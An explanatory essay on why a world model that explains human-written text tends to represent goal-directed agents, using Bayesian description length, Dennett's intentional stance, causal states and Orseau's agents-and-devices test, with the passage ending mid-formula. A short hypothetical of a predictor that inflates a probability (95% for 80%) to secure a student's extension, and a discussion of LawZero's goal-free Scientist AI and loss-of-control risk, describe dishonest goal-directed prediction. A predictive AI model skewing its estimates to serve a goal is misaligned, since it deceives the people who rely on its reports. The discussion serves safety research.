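# Why explaining human-generated data leads a world model to represent goal-directed agents

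## What does it mean for a world model to contain an agent?

A world model is a system's learned account of how its data come about, which it uses to explain and predict them. People wrote much of the data that current AI systems learn from, and they had reasons for writing it. A good account of such data may therefore have to include those people, what they believed and what they wanted. This is broader than the way researchers often picture world models, as maps of physical surroundings such as the walls of a maze or the pieces on a game board. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have each worked on parts of this idea, and it now matters in practice because some AI researchers want to build systems that understand goal-directed behaviour without having goals.

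### A request for two more days

A university lecturer receives an email at 11.40 on a Tuesday night. The student who sent it says they have had flu since Sunday and have finished half of a report, and asks to hand it in on Friday instead of Wednesday.

Any ordinary explanation of this email soon refers to what the student believed, wanted and planned. The student believed that the report would not be ready in time and that this lecturer could move the date. The student wanted a decent mark and no late penalty. The plan was to ask before the deadline passed, give a reason that lecturers accept, and name a new date close enough to seem modest. Together these explain why the student wrote at that hour, mentioned flu and asked for Friday, though the student states hardly any of them.

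A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes but that an explanation assumes, because it helps to account for what people do observe. The student's wish to avoid a penalty is one. The flu is another, since the lecturer has only the student's word for it. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a record that someone made a claim, which leaves open whether the claim is true, goes by the name of "communication act". (LawZero is a non-profit AI safety organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded.)

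A hypothesis is one candidate explanation of the data, and a world model can hold several and weigh them against each other. Here are two. On the flu hypothesis, the student is ill, has fallen behind and wants to avoid the penalty. On the excuse hypothesis, the student is well, has fallen behind for some other reason, wants to avoid the penalty, and believes that illness is the reason most likely to work. Bayes' rule gives the weights:

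$$P(H \mid D) \propto P(H) \times P(D \mid H)$$

The prior, $P(H)$, is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. The likelihood, $P(D \mid H)$, is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The posterior, $P(H \mid D)$, is the product of the two, rescaled so that the posteriors of all hypotheses add up to one.

The prior has to come from somewhere, and one tradition ties it to brevity. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, let it fall exponentially with the number of bits it takes to state the hypothesis: each extra bit halves the prior, and ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. With such a prior, taking logarithms turns the product in Bayes' rule into a sum of lengths,

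$$L(H) + L(D \mid H), \qquad L(D \mid H) = -\log_2 P(D \mid H).$$

This sum is the description length, the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis plus the number needed to state the data to someone who already knows the hypothesis. The hypothesis with the shortest description length has the highest posterior probability.

In an example with invented numbers, the flu hypothesis takes 40 bits to state, and the excuse hypothesis takes 43 because it contains an extra belief about lecturers. The email takes 60 bits to encode under the flu hypothesis and 59 under the excuse hypothesis, so the totals are 100 and 102. A gap of two bits is a factor of four in probability, so if these are the only two hypotheses, flu has a posterior of 80%. Then a friend posts a photograph of the student at a concert on Monday evening. People with flu seldom go to concerts, so the photograph takes 12 bits to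 encode under the flu hypothesis and only 4 under the excuse hypothesis. The totals become 112 and 106, and the odds are now 64 to 1 in favour of the excuse.

Both hypotheses attribute wants and beliefs to the student, so the sum only compares two accounts of the student's mind. It does not yet show that a hypothesis attributing neither would do worse.

The number of bits is also not fully objective, because it depends on the language used to encode hypotheses. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that there is a principled way to encode data given a hypothesis, but no clear guideline for encoding the hypotheses themselves. If the language has a short word for "wants", hypotheses about goals take few bits to state. Any code for hypotheses gives a consistent method as the amount of data grows without limit, but a lecturer has only a few emails from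 any one student, so the choice of code can still matter. Bengio and colleagues also consider the choice of language important, and leave it open.

### Beliefs, desires, intentions and plans

Everyday words such as "want" and "believe" need sharper definitions before they can serve as latent variables. Functionalism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, defines a mental state by its role rather than by what it is made of. The role consists of what causes the state, how it interacts with other mental states, and what behaviour it leads to. This definition suits a world model because its evidence is mostly what people did and wrote, and very rarely what went on in their brains.

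Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, spells the roles out with the belief-desire-intention model, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman. The world is in one of a set of possible states. A belief $B$ is the agent's estimate of which state that is, for instance a probability for each. A desire $D$ is a ranking or weighting of possible future states. Out of the two the agent forms an intention $I$, which concerns how to behave in order to reach a state that it desires. The intention leads to an action, the action changes the world, and what the agent observes next revises its beliefs. Some intentions are communicative: the agent means to pass on information that will lead someone else to act in a useful way. The resulting action is an utterance, $U$. Andreas then describes the origin of a body of text in three steps:

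$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot \mid I)$$

The sign $\sim$ means "is a random draw from". A person has beliefs $B$ and desires $D$, forms an intention $I$ that fits them, and puts it into words $U$. In the example, $U$ is the email and $I$ is the intention to get the lecturer to agree to Friday. A language model's training data contain $U$ for an enormous number of writers, but not their $B$, $D$ or $I$.

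Bengio and colleagues describe planning as reasoning about which sequence of actions will be most successful. A plan is therefore roughly an intention with several steps ordered in time, such as writing tonight, waiting for the reply, finishing on Thursday and handing the work in on Friday.

Beliefs and desires are both hidden and both shape behaviour, but Andreas distinguishes them by their mutual information with other quantities, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A belief has high mutual information with what the agent has observed in the past, while a desire is independent of those observations but has high mutual information with what the agent does. If the course handbook had given Friday as the deadline, the student would have believed that instead, but would still have wanted a decent mark. The test works best for basic desires like that one. The student's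 wish for an extension also affects what the student does, but it carries information about past observations, because it arose only from reading that the deadline is Wednesday. Most of the wants that people express in writing depend on observations in this way, so the line between belief and desire is blurrier in practice than the definition suggests.

Andreas also warns that the three steps are a simplification. Moods shape text too, some writing has no particular intention behind it, and some has no writer. For example, if the lecturer is on leave, the student's email triggers an out-of-office reply that no one decides to send at that moment.

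### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned explaining things by beliefs and desires into an explicit method. *Intentional Systems* (1971) argues that something is an intentional system only in relation to the strategy of a person who is trying to explain and predict it. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) calls this strategy the intentional stance. The person treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. The alternatives are to predict from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, or from what it is designed to do, as people do with alarm clocks. Dennett's best case for the stance is an overheard telephone call in which a woman learns that her husband is bringing the boss home for dinner and asks for a bottle of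 wine. The listener predicts that within the hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A Martian who knew only physics would have to track every vehicle and traffic light on the way to make the same prediction. Saying that a lectern "desires" to stay exactly where it is also fits its behaviour, but adds no predictive power, since everyone already knew that it would stay put. Anyone is free to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective matter, and Dennett counts a system as a believer in the full sense if the stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in great detail.

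### Data from agents, models of agents, and agents

Suppose that a model has learned from millions of emails like the student's. None of these three claims follows from the others: that agents produced the model's data, that the model represents agents, and that the model is an agent. A table of letter frequencies from a million emails is derived from what people wrote for a purpose, but it represents neither the people nor their purposes. An explanation can also represent an agent where there is none, as when Dennett's electrician explained that lightning wants the best way to ground and sometimes gets tricked into a worse one. And a robot vacuum cleaner can pursue a clean floor even if the only thing it represents is a floor plan.

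Representing an agent has to mean more than predicting one well. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, point out that a big enough look-up table could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly, and that it would be unhelpful to credit the table with a model of the game. Their criterion concerns what is inside the network. Let $W$ be the world, $\alpha$ the process that turns the world into input data, and $f_1$ the part of the network's computation that turns the input into internal activity. The network contains a world model $M$ if there are two functions, $\varphi$ from the world to $M$ and $g$ from the internal activity to $M$, such that

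$$\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha.$$

The condition is that reading $M$ off the network gives the same answer as reading it off the world. Both functions must be simple, or the condition would be trivial to meet. Li and colleagues add that the model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could extract $M$ straight from the input. Their example is a network that other researchers had trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased or annoyed, and Li and colleagues call this a model of the writer's state of mind. In the case of the email, a network would pass if a simple function of its activity recovered, say, that the student is behind with the work, and no equally simple function of the words did. The definition covers the present state of the world but not the effects of actions, so a network could pass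 by representing what the student wants without representing what the student will do about it.

Andreas built a toy case in which a model represents agents but is clearly not one of them. Each article in an imaginary encyclopedia has a single author, who is one of three types. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 of these articles, each with ten propositions and no label for its author, and trained a small neural network to predict them. A linear readout of the network's internal state early in an article identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. Without this intervention, it produced articles of all three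 types in about equal shares. The network as a whole therefore has no consistent view of which propositions are true, although it can write like someone who does. The experiment isn't evidence about goals, because its simulated authors have beliefs but no desires. It does show that a model can learn a hidden property of writers from their text alone, and use it, without having that property itself.

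Bengio and colleagues propose three "pillars" of agency, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the range of actions open to the system. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others when all else is equal. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to learn and reason with it. A predictor whose only output is the probability that the student really had flu may be highly intelligent, but its affordances are narrow because it can only return a number. It becomes goal-directed if it returns 95% when the evidence supports 80%, in order to get the student the extension. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues held that removing any one pillar would deal with most of the risk of losing control of an AI system. *The Scientist AI*, a later overview from LawZero (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), claims only a substantial reduction in risk, which is easier to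 defend when every pillar comes in degrees.

Language models are a borderline case. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that a model trained purely to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but that it is easy to make it so. If someone gives such a model the first line of the student's email, lets it write the rest, and connects it to a mail account, the model will send a request for an extension. A representation of what a student in that position would want shapes the request, and a lecturer may well grant it. Dennett's criterion does not help much here, because the intentional stance would predict the model's output about as well as a student's for the length of one email. With a different first line, though, the same model would write the lecturer's refusal. The pillars make it important to check whether any preference persists from one prompt to the next,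 since Bengio and colleagues think that pursuing a goal requires a lasting state that keeps track of it.

This matters for Scientist AI, LawZero's proposed system, which is meant to explain human data and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares it to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the system treat expressions of goals as evidence to explain, not as drives to adopt. If human text cannot be explained well without beliefs, desires and plans, such a system will contain detailed accounts of how people persuade, deceive and protect themselves. Its safety will then depend on whether these remain accounts of other people and do not become goals of its own.

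## Why would explaining human data require beliefs, desires and plans?

The student's email left open whether an explanation of human data needs beliefs and wants at all. The argument that it does has five premises:

1. People's beliefs, desires and plans are among the causes of what they write and do.
2. These causes leave traces in the data, because people who believe or want different things tend to carry on differently.
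3. A system that predicts human data as well as possible must therefore carry whatever information about beliefs and desires affects what comes next.
4. Once the data cover enough people and situations, the shortest way to carry that information is to state the beliefs and desires and work out the behaviour from them.
5. World models favour short explanations, either because their prior does or because their memory is limited.

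If all of this holds, a world model that explains human data well will tend to contain beliefs, desires and plans as latent variables. The claim about information is a theorem, given some assumptions. Most of the objections concern the claim about length, which depends on the numbers.

### From hidden causes to text

In Andreas's three-step model of text, the training data contain only the utterance $U$. Its probability is a sum over the beliefs $B$, desires $D$ and intentions $I$ that nobody recorded:

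$$p(U) = \sum_{B,D,I} p_{\text{agent}}(B,D)\; p_{\text{intention}}(I \mid B,D)\; p_{\text{utterance}}(U \mid I)$$

This is the marginal distribution of $U$, and Andreas describes a language model as a smoothed version of it. The goal has been summed out, so $p(U)$ has no variable for it.

Goals come back as soon as a model has to continue a text. Split $U$ into a beginning $U_1$ and a remainder $U_2$. Then

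$$p(U_2 \mid U_1) = \sum_{I} p(I \mid U_1)\; p(U_2 \mid U_1, I).$$

The factor $p(I \mid U_1)$ is a posterior over the author's intention, given the text so far. The ideal continuation is an average over possible intentions, weighted by their probability. Andreas illustrates this with a text that begins by announcing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Presumably very few authors believe this, so general knowledge of rutabagas is little help in predicting the rest of the sentence, and a plausible continuation depends on what else such an author is likely to believe.

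However, a system could produce the left-hand side of the equation without computing the right-hand side, even though the two are equal. A learner may also fail to find the right hidden variables. Andreas compares the problem to learning grammar from unlabelled sentences, where programs often learn the wrong structure and a few dozen labelled examples greatly improve the results.

### What an optimal predictor has to keep

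Computational mechanics, a theory with roots in statistical physics, gives a more exact answer to what a predictor must contain. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, put two histories $h$ and $h'$ into the same "causal state" if and only if

$$P(\text{future} \mid h) = P(\text{future} \mid h') \quad \text{for every possible future.}$$

They prove that knowing the causal state is as good for prediction as knowing the entire history. Any other grouping of histories that predicts equally well may split a causal state into smaller groups, but it can't mix histories from different causal states, except histories with zero probability. Of all the groupings that predict this well, the causal states need the least memory, and no other grouping needs as little, which is why they write that "Occam's Razor all but forces us to use them."

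Mixing groups that behave differently makes predictions worse. Suppose half the drivers who reach a junction are going to the station and always turn left, while the other half are going to the hospital and always turn right. Their earlier turns show which group each driver belongs to. An observer who keeps the groups apart can predict every turn with certainty, while one who lumps them together can only forecast 50:50 and needs one extra bit per driver to record what happened. The general proof also relies on the fact that a mixture of different distributions is more uncertain than its parts are on average.

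An optimal predictor must therefore keep information about where drivers are going, but only as much as affects its forecasts. If two offices stand at the same junction, drivers heading for either can share a state. So can a driver catching a train and one meeting a friend off it, provided that nothing they do later tells them apart. A causal state is a set of histories with an arbitrary label, so it need not resemble a destination.

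The theorems assume discrete observations and a stationary process, meaning one whose statistics stay the same over time. Human behaviour is only roughly stationary, since people learn and language changes. The causal states are also optimal for predicting futures of every length. A system that only has to predict the next few words could merge histories that diverge much later, so it might not represent a long-term plan that has not yet affected anything. Early in a history, even an ideal observer is still working out which state the process is in, much like someone reading the opening lines of an email. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) treats this as the computational effort of synchronising with the process.

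### A town of commuters

The theory measures how much memory the current state takes up, but not the length of the rules that connect states to behaviour. The advantage of goals is that they shorten these rules.

Imagine a town with 100 junctions and four exits at each. An observer wants to describe which exit every commuter would take at every junction. One choice out of four takes 2 bits, so a full table of turns costs 200 bits per commuter. Alternatively, the observer can suppose that each commuter is heading for one of the junctions by the shortest route. Naming a destination takes $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits. The observer also needs a map and a planner, the procedure that finds the route. Say that these cost 5,000 bits together. (Listing where each of the 400 exits leads takes about 2,660 bits, which leaves about 2,340 for the planner.) All commuters share them, so the observer pays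 this cost once. For $n$ commuters the goal account is shorter when

$$5000 + 6.64\,n < 200\,n, \qquad \text{that is, when } n > 25.9.$$

It becomes shorter from the 26th commuter, when the gap is 27 bits. Under a prior that halves with every bit, that gap means odds of more than 100 million to 1.

Real commuters don't always take the shortest route. If each of them departs from it at one junction in ten, recording the exceptions takes about 63 bits per commuter, and the account based on goals becomes the shorter one from the 39th commuter onward.

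An observer who wants to avoid representing goals can save space by storing one table per destination instead of one per commuter. Everyone with the same destination follows the same table, so the observer needs only 100 tables, which take 20,000 bits in total, and a number from 1 to 100 for each commuter to show which table they follow.

| Account | Shared cost (bits) | Cost per commuter (bits) | Total for 25 | Total for 26 | Total for 1,000 |
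|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate table for each commuter | 0 | 200 | 5,000 | 5,200 | 200,000 |
| A library of 100 tables | 20,000 | 6.6 | 20,166 | 20,173 | 26,644 |
| Map, planner and destinations | 5,000 | 6.6 | 5,166 | 5,173 | 11,644 |

Two commuters get different library numbers exactly when their behaviour differs, without any reference to where either is going. The numbers carry the same information as the destinations and take the same number of bits. The library and the planner therefore predict equally well, and the reason to prefer the planner is that its shared part is 15,000 bits shorter.

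Then the council closes a road. Under the goal account, the observer deletes the road in both directions, which takes about 17 bits, and the planner works out everyone's new route from the old destinations. Both versions of the tables still predict that drivers will use the closed road, so the observer has to watch new journeys and correct the entries one by one.

How commuters respond to the closure also depends on their beliefs. One who has heard about it turns off early, while one who hasn't drives up to the barrier and turns round. If ten roads might be open or closed, a commuter could believe any of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. Tables for all of them would take 204,800 bits per commuter, whereas recording the combination the commuter currently believes takes 10 bits on top of the destination. An early objection to defining desires by behaviour was similar, because what someone does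 about one desire depends on their beliefs and other desires. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) retells it with the example of someone who wants an ice cream cone. They will reach for one only if they recognise it as ice cream and not, say, a tube of axle grease, and only if they don't mind owing a favour in return. Tables have to cover every combination of beliefs and desires, but a planner can take each as a separate input and work out the plan from them, so the plan doesn't need to be stored.

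LawZero uses the same reasoning to argue that a reasonably efficient predictor cannot be accurate just by memorising facts and has to learn general truths about how the world is structured. The argument would fail without the efficiency condition, as several of the objections below show.

### Explaining speech without mental causes

In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), the behaviourist B. F. Skinner tried to explain speech without beliefs and desires. He appealed instead to the stimuli around a speaker and to reinforcement, the past consequences that made a response more likely. Noam Chomsky's 1959 review of the book, which became the best-known attack on this programme, considers a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch". On Skinner's account, some subtle property of the painting controls the response. But if the person had said that the painting hung too low or clashed with the wallpaper,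 a different property would have been the stimulus. The theorist can identify the stimulus only after hearing the remark. Specifying the stimulus therefore takes about as many bits as writing down the remark itself, so the explanation doesn't shorten the description. Chomsky similarly objected that Skinner had stretched the word "reinforcement" so far that "this reinforces her" meant little more than "she wants this" or "she likes this".

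Behaviourism now has few declared supporters, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, although experimental psychology still insists on measurable variables. This decline is fairly weak evidence that explaining human data requires beliefs, desires and plans. It shows that one vocabulary failed, and Chomsky's alternative was mainly about knowledge of grammar, not desires. Modern language models also start without any built-in mental vocabulary, and they predict text extremely well. Experiments on trained networks are needed to determine whether they do this without representing the people who wrote the text.

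### Can the hidden terms be removed?

Skinner also had an argument that applies to every science that assumes hidden things. Suppose that an observable event causes an inner state, and the inner state causes an observable response. If both links are lawful, a law must also lead straight from the event to the response, and we could look for that law instead. Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, turned this into a puzzle about theories as a whole. A theory's hidden terms seem unnecessary whether or not they succeed in connecting observations, because they are useless if they fail and a direct law could replace them if they succeed.

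The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) distinguishes two senses of "theoretical term", and "desire" fits both. The word refers to something that nobody observes, and its meaning arguably comes from the theory in which it appears.

A theorem by the logician William Craig shows that the replacement is possible. Ketland gives a short proof in *Craig's Theorem*. Suppose a computer can list all the consequences of a theory that mention only observable things, as $F(0), F(1), F(2)$ and so on. The proof replaces each $F(n)$ with $n+1$ copies of the same sentence joined by "and". This doesn't change the sentence's meaning, but it lets a computer check whether any given sentence is on the new list by counting the copies, computing the sentence at that position in the original list, and comparing the two. The new sentences can therefore serve as axioms. They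 imply everything observable that the old theory implied, and contain none of its hidden terms. Ketland mentions that the theorem could apply to theories about mental states.

Hempel accepted the theorem but denied that it makes hidden terms unnecessary. Craig's method always produces infinitely many axioms, even when a few would be enough, so a full list of them would have an infinite description length. A finite program can specify them by deriving consequences from the original theory, discarding those that mention hidden states, and padding the rest. But this program contains the whole theory of beliefs and desires, plus some extra code. Ketland reports the related criticism that Craig's system is "parasitic" on the original.

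Hempel's other reply concerns evidence that falls short of proof. White phosphorus smells like garlic, dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether, and burns the skin. It also ignites at 30°C, so someone who finds a lump with the first five properties will infer that it is probably white phosphorus and predict that it will burst into flames in warm air. In Hempel's simplified version of the theory, no observation proves that something is white phosphorus. The theory therefore has no observable consequences except logical truths, and what Craig's method keeps of it cannot support the prediction. Mental states are also inferred from inconclusive evidence, as when a late email, a mention of illness and a modest request all suggest that a student wants to avoid a penalty.

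This reply is weaker than the one about length, because it depends on leaving probabilities out of the theory. If the theory assigns a probability to every combination of properties, we can sum over "phosphorus" and "not phosphorus" and still predict the flames from the five symptoms. The marginal $p(U)$ sums over an author's goals in the same way. *Craig's Theorem and Scientific Instrumentalism* also rejects the argument that Craig's method loses inductive power. It argues that the method instead loses explanatory power, on each of ten accounts of what an explanation is.

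The hidden term still reduces how many numbers are needed to describe the data. The example has six observable properties, counting the flames, so a table with a probability for every combination needs $2^6 - 1 = 63$ numbers. With the hidden term, 13 are enough. One gives how common phosphorus is, and two for each property give its probability with and without phosphorus. With 20 properties, the table needs 1,048,575 numbers, while the description with the hidden term needs 41. This assumes that the properties are independent of each other once we know whether the lump is phosphorus. If they also affect each other directly, the reduction is smaller.

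### Predictors that do without beliefs

The physics-only Martians in Dennett's example come from an objection by Robert Nozick. They foresee, particle by particle, every movement of a stockbroker's fingers on the telephone as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, without mentioning a belief. Dennett answers that they would miss a real pattern, because countless other finger movements, by countless other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. This is convincing as a point about understanding, but premise 3 is only about prediction, and Dennett's answer doesn't show that the Martians would predict any worse.

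The case is also a weaker counterexample than it seems. As *What Is a Macrostate?* states the earlier theorem, any fully predictive grouping of histories is a refinement of the causal states. So if the Martians predict the broker's orders perfectly, some function of their description recovers whatever about the broker's intentions affects those orders. That function would be extremely complicated, so the Martians would not have a model of the broker's mind under Li and colleagues' definition, which requires a simple function. Actual world models could not predict the way the Martians do, because their data are mostly text, images and recorded choices, without particle positions, and no computer could run the Martians' calculation.

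Block's counterexample is a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Only finitely many strings of sentences can be typed within an hour, so a large enough team could in principle list every such conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write whatever Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would have said. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the judge's next sentence, it searches again using the whole conversation so far. It would converse as well as Aunt Bertha for an hour, but in Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster". *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's reason for this verdict and looks to the machine's linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. Whichever view of intelligence is right, the machine shows that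 good conversation does not logically require beliefs or a model of anyone's beliefs.

But the list would be absurdly long. Suppose the judge types 50 sentences and chooses each from only 1,000 possibilities. That already gives $10^{150}$ conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Creating the list also involved modelling a mind, because Block's programmers wrote it by working out what Aunt Bertha would say, before anyone switched the machine on. A machine that instead learned its list from recorded conversations would have no reply the first time a judge typed something new.

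### What if there are no beliefs?

The philosopher Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that beliefs and desires belong to a theory, everyday psychology, and that the theory is false. He objected that it had barely changed since ancient Greece and explained little about sleep, memory or mental illness. He expected a mature neuroscience to replace it rather than refine it. This position, eliminativism, denies the first premise, because if beliefs and desires don't exist, they can't cause anyone to write an email.

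One possible answer is that a description can be useful without being strictly true. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote Dennett's sketch of a view on which, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, but talk of them remains "practically indispensable". The commuter example requires only that such talk be useful. The goal account would be just as short even if neuroscientists found nothing in commuters' brains that deserved the name "destination". People also constantly explain themselves and each other in terms of what they think and want, so a model of their text has to account for these ideas even if they are mistaken.

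The argument does not rule out eliminativism. If some other theory described human behaviour in fewer bits, an ideal world model would come to use that theory instead, and might no longer represent beliefs and desires. It would still need to distinguish people who are going to act differently, because the result about causal states would still apply. Whether its new variables counted as beliefs and desires would depend on how closely they matched the roles that functionalists use to define those states.

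### What "forces" can mean

Craig's axioms, the Martians and Block's machine all reproduce human behaviour, or its observable laws, without using beliefs as variables. So explaining human data does not logically require a world model to represent beliefs. But the data can put the alternatives at a disadvantage, and the size of that disadvantage depends on the prior, the available compute and the breadth of the data.

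The prior matters because the length of the map and planner, 5,000 bits here, depends on the observer's language. In a language poorly suited to describing search, they might take 50,000 bits, and the goal account would not become shorter until the 259th commuter.

A limited compute budget can instead favor a table of stored responses over a planner, because the table is faster to use even though it takes longer to write down. Andreas points out that standard planning methods search through many branches with no fixed limit on the number of steps, while the language models of 2022 did a fixed amount of computation for each word. Letting a model write out intermediate steps, which has since become common, eases this constraint without removing it. A system with little time but plenty of memory may therefore store responses to common situations and work from goals only in unusual ones, much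 as people drive to work out of habit and think about the route when a road is closed.

The breadth of the data may matter most. The 200-bit table covers what a commuter would do at all 100 junctions. If the observer only sees each commuter make the same ten-turn drive from home to work, a record of the turns takes 20 bits, and the goal account does not become shorter until the 375th commuter. If no road ever closes, the goal account also loses its advantage in handling closures. Human text is much broader, because it comes from millions of people in situations that seldom repeat exactly. The pressure to represent what people believe and want should be correspondingly strong, but measuring how strong requires real data and real models.

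## When is a goal a better explanation than a fixed rule?

The commuter example compared a planner with tables of turns, and the planner was the better explanation once there were enough commuters. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn that comparison into a general test that an artificial observer could run on any system, using only its behaviour. They call a system a device when it is described directly by its input-output rule, and an agent when it is described by a goal from which the observer has to work out the actions. The same system can have both descriptions, so the test compares how well each one predicts its behaviour.

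### Agents and devices

At each time step the system receives an input $x$ and returns an output $y$. The observer starts with a set of possible devices, gives each device $d$ a prior weight $w_d$, and averages their predictions:

$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d \, d(y \mid x)$$

This is the probability of the observed outputs if the system is some device. The weights add up to one, so considering more devices does not in itself raise this probability.

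For agents, each candidate goal is a utility function $u$, which scores outcomes. The observer works out which actions are best for $u$ and assumes that the agent takes one of them with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$. Without this allowance, one wrong turn would rule out a goal for good. The observer doesn't know the error rate either, and so averages over error rates as well as goals:

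$$M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u \int_0^1 \pi_{u,\varepsilon}(y \mid x)\, d\varepsilon$$

Here $\pi_{u,\varepsilon}$ is the policy of an agent with goal $u$ and error rate $\varepsilon$, meaning the rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation. The two mixtures each get a prior probability of one half, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}.$$

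Orseau and colleagues introduce the idea with three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola rather than some other curve, while Newton's laws give the curve directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo can choose strong moves without searching ahead, so it is as reactive as the thermostat. But its rule is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes only a few words. Predicting its next move from that goal is hard, though, because it requires working out which moves win.

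### Six trajectories

Orseau and colleagues tried the formula on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices choose each move based on the triangle's last move and what is in the cell ahead. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are $4^{24}$ (about 280 trillion) deterministic rules. The device mixture learns by counting. When a situation first comes up, it gives every move a probability of 1/4, and the next time it gives 2/5 to the move the triangle made the first time. The agents have only four possible goals, one for each balloon.

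The paper reports natural logarithms, which convert to the following numbers of bits:

| Trajectory | Cost as a device (bits) | Cost as an agent (bits) | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | about 4 in a billion |
| Follows the walls | 29.0 | 65.7 | below 1 in 10 million |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | 99.9% |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a detour | 120.5 | 103.9 | 99.999% |
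| Heads for one balloon, then turns towards another | 93.0 | 43.7 | over 99.999% |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 | 8% |

The detour took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, so a system can count as an agent without being efficient. The 8% for random movement is less informative than it seems, because both mixtures need more than the 200 bits it takes to list 100 random moves at 2 bits each. The test compares only agents and devices, so it favors one of them even when neither explains the behavior.

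Whether the trajectory with the change of target looks like an agent's depends on whether the observer allows agents to switch goals. Orseau and colleagues allow a switch with probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. If the agent has to keep one goal throughout, the agent explanation takes 132.9 bits instead of 43.7, and the same movements become overwhelming evidence for a device. People often change their minds, so an observer who allows each person only one lasting goal could wrongly conclude that fixed rules explain them better.

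### How to charge for computation

The verdicts in the grid are so clear partly because the devices remember only one move, which leaves no room for a planner. Orseau and colleagues also consider a much wider set, every rule that a computer program can follow, with a prior that halves for each extra bit of program. Some of these programs plan. Suppose that a planner able to handle any goal is $c$ bits long. Every agent is then also a device that costs at most $c$ bits more, so

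$$M_d \geq 2^{-c} M_g \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) \leq \frac{1}{1 + 2^{-c}}.$$

However long the observer watches, the odds in favour of an agent can't exceed $2^c$ to 1.

This redescription still includes the goal. The program for the device contains a planner and a goal to feed into it, much as the program for Craig's axioms contained the whole theory it was supposed to replace. The commuter example counted the map and planner toward the complexity of the goal explanation, so by this standard that explanation already described a device that plans. In practice, what matters for a world model is whether its variables include a goal, and here they do, whichever description we use.

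The bound holds under a prior that ignores computing time. A prior that also penalises slow programs, called a speed prior, greatly weakens it, because a device that plans is now penalised for the time its planning takes. But if the penalty leaves out the time the observer spends working out the agents' best actions, the bias favours agents instead, and nearly everything may look like one. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by counting the length of each goal twice, but only as an example, and the factor of two has no principled basis.

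McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, raise the opposite problem. They prove that for any deterministic behaviour, some combination of goal and beliefs makes it the only optimal behaviour. The observer can always suppose that the system believes any other behaviour would make success impossible. They present this as a challenge to anyone who wants to detect agents by their behaviour. Orseau and colleagues' test can meet much of this challenge if longer goals get lower priors, because a goal like this has to spell out the whole rule and so is no shorter than the rule itself. McGregor and colleagues also doubt that such attributions are often useful, and acknowledge that their framework cannot rank attributions from better to worse.

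### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the extent to which a goal predicts a system's decisions better than chance. For a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $U$,

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

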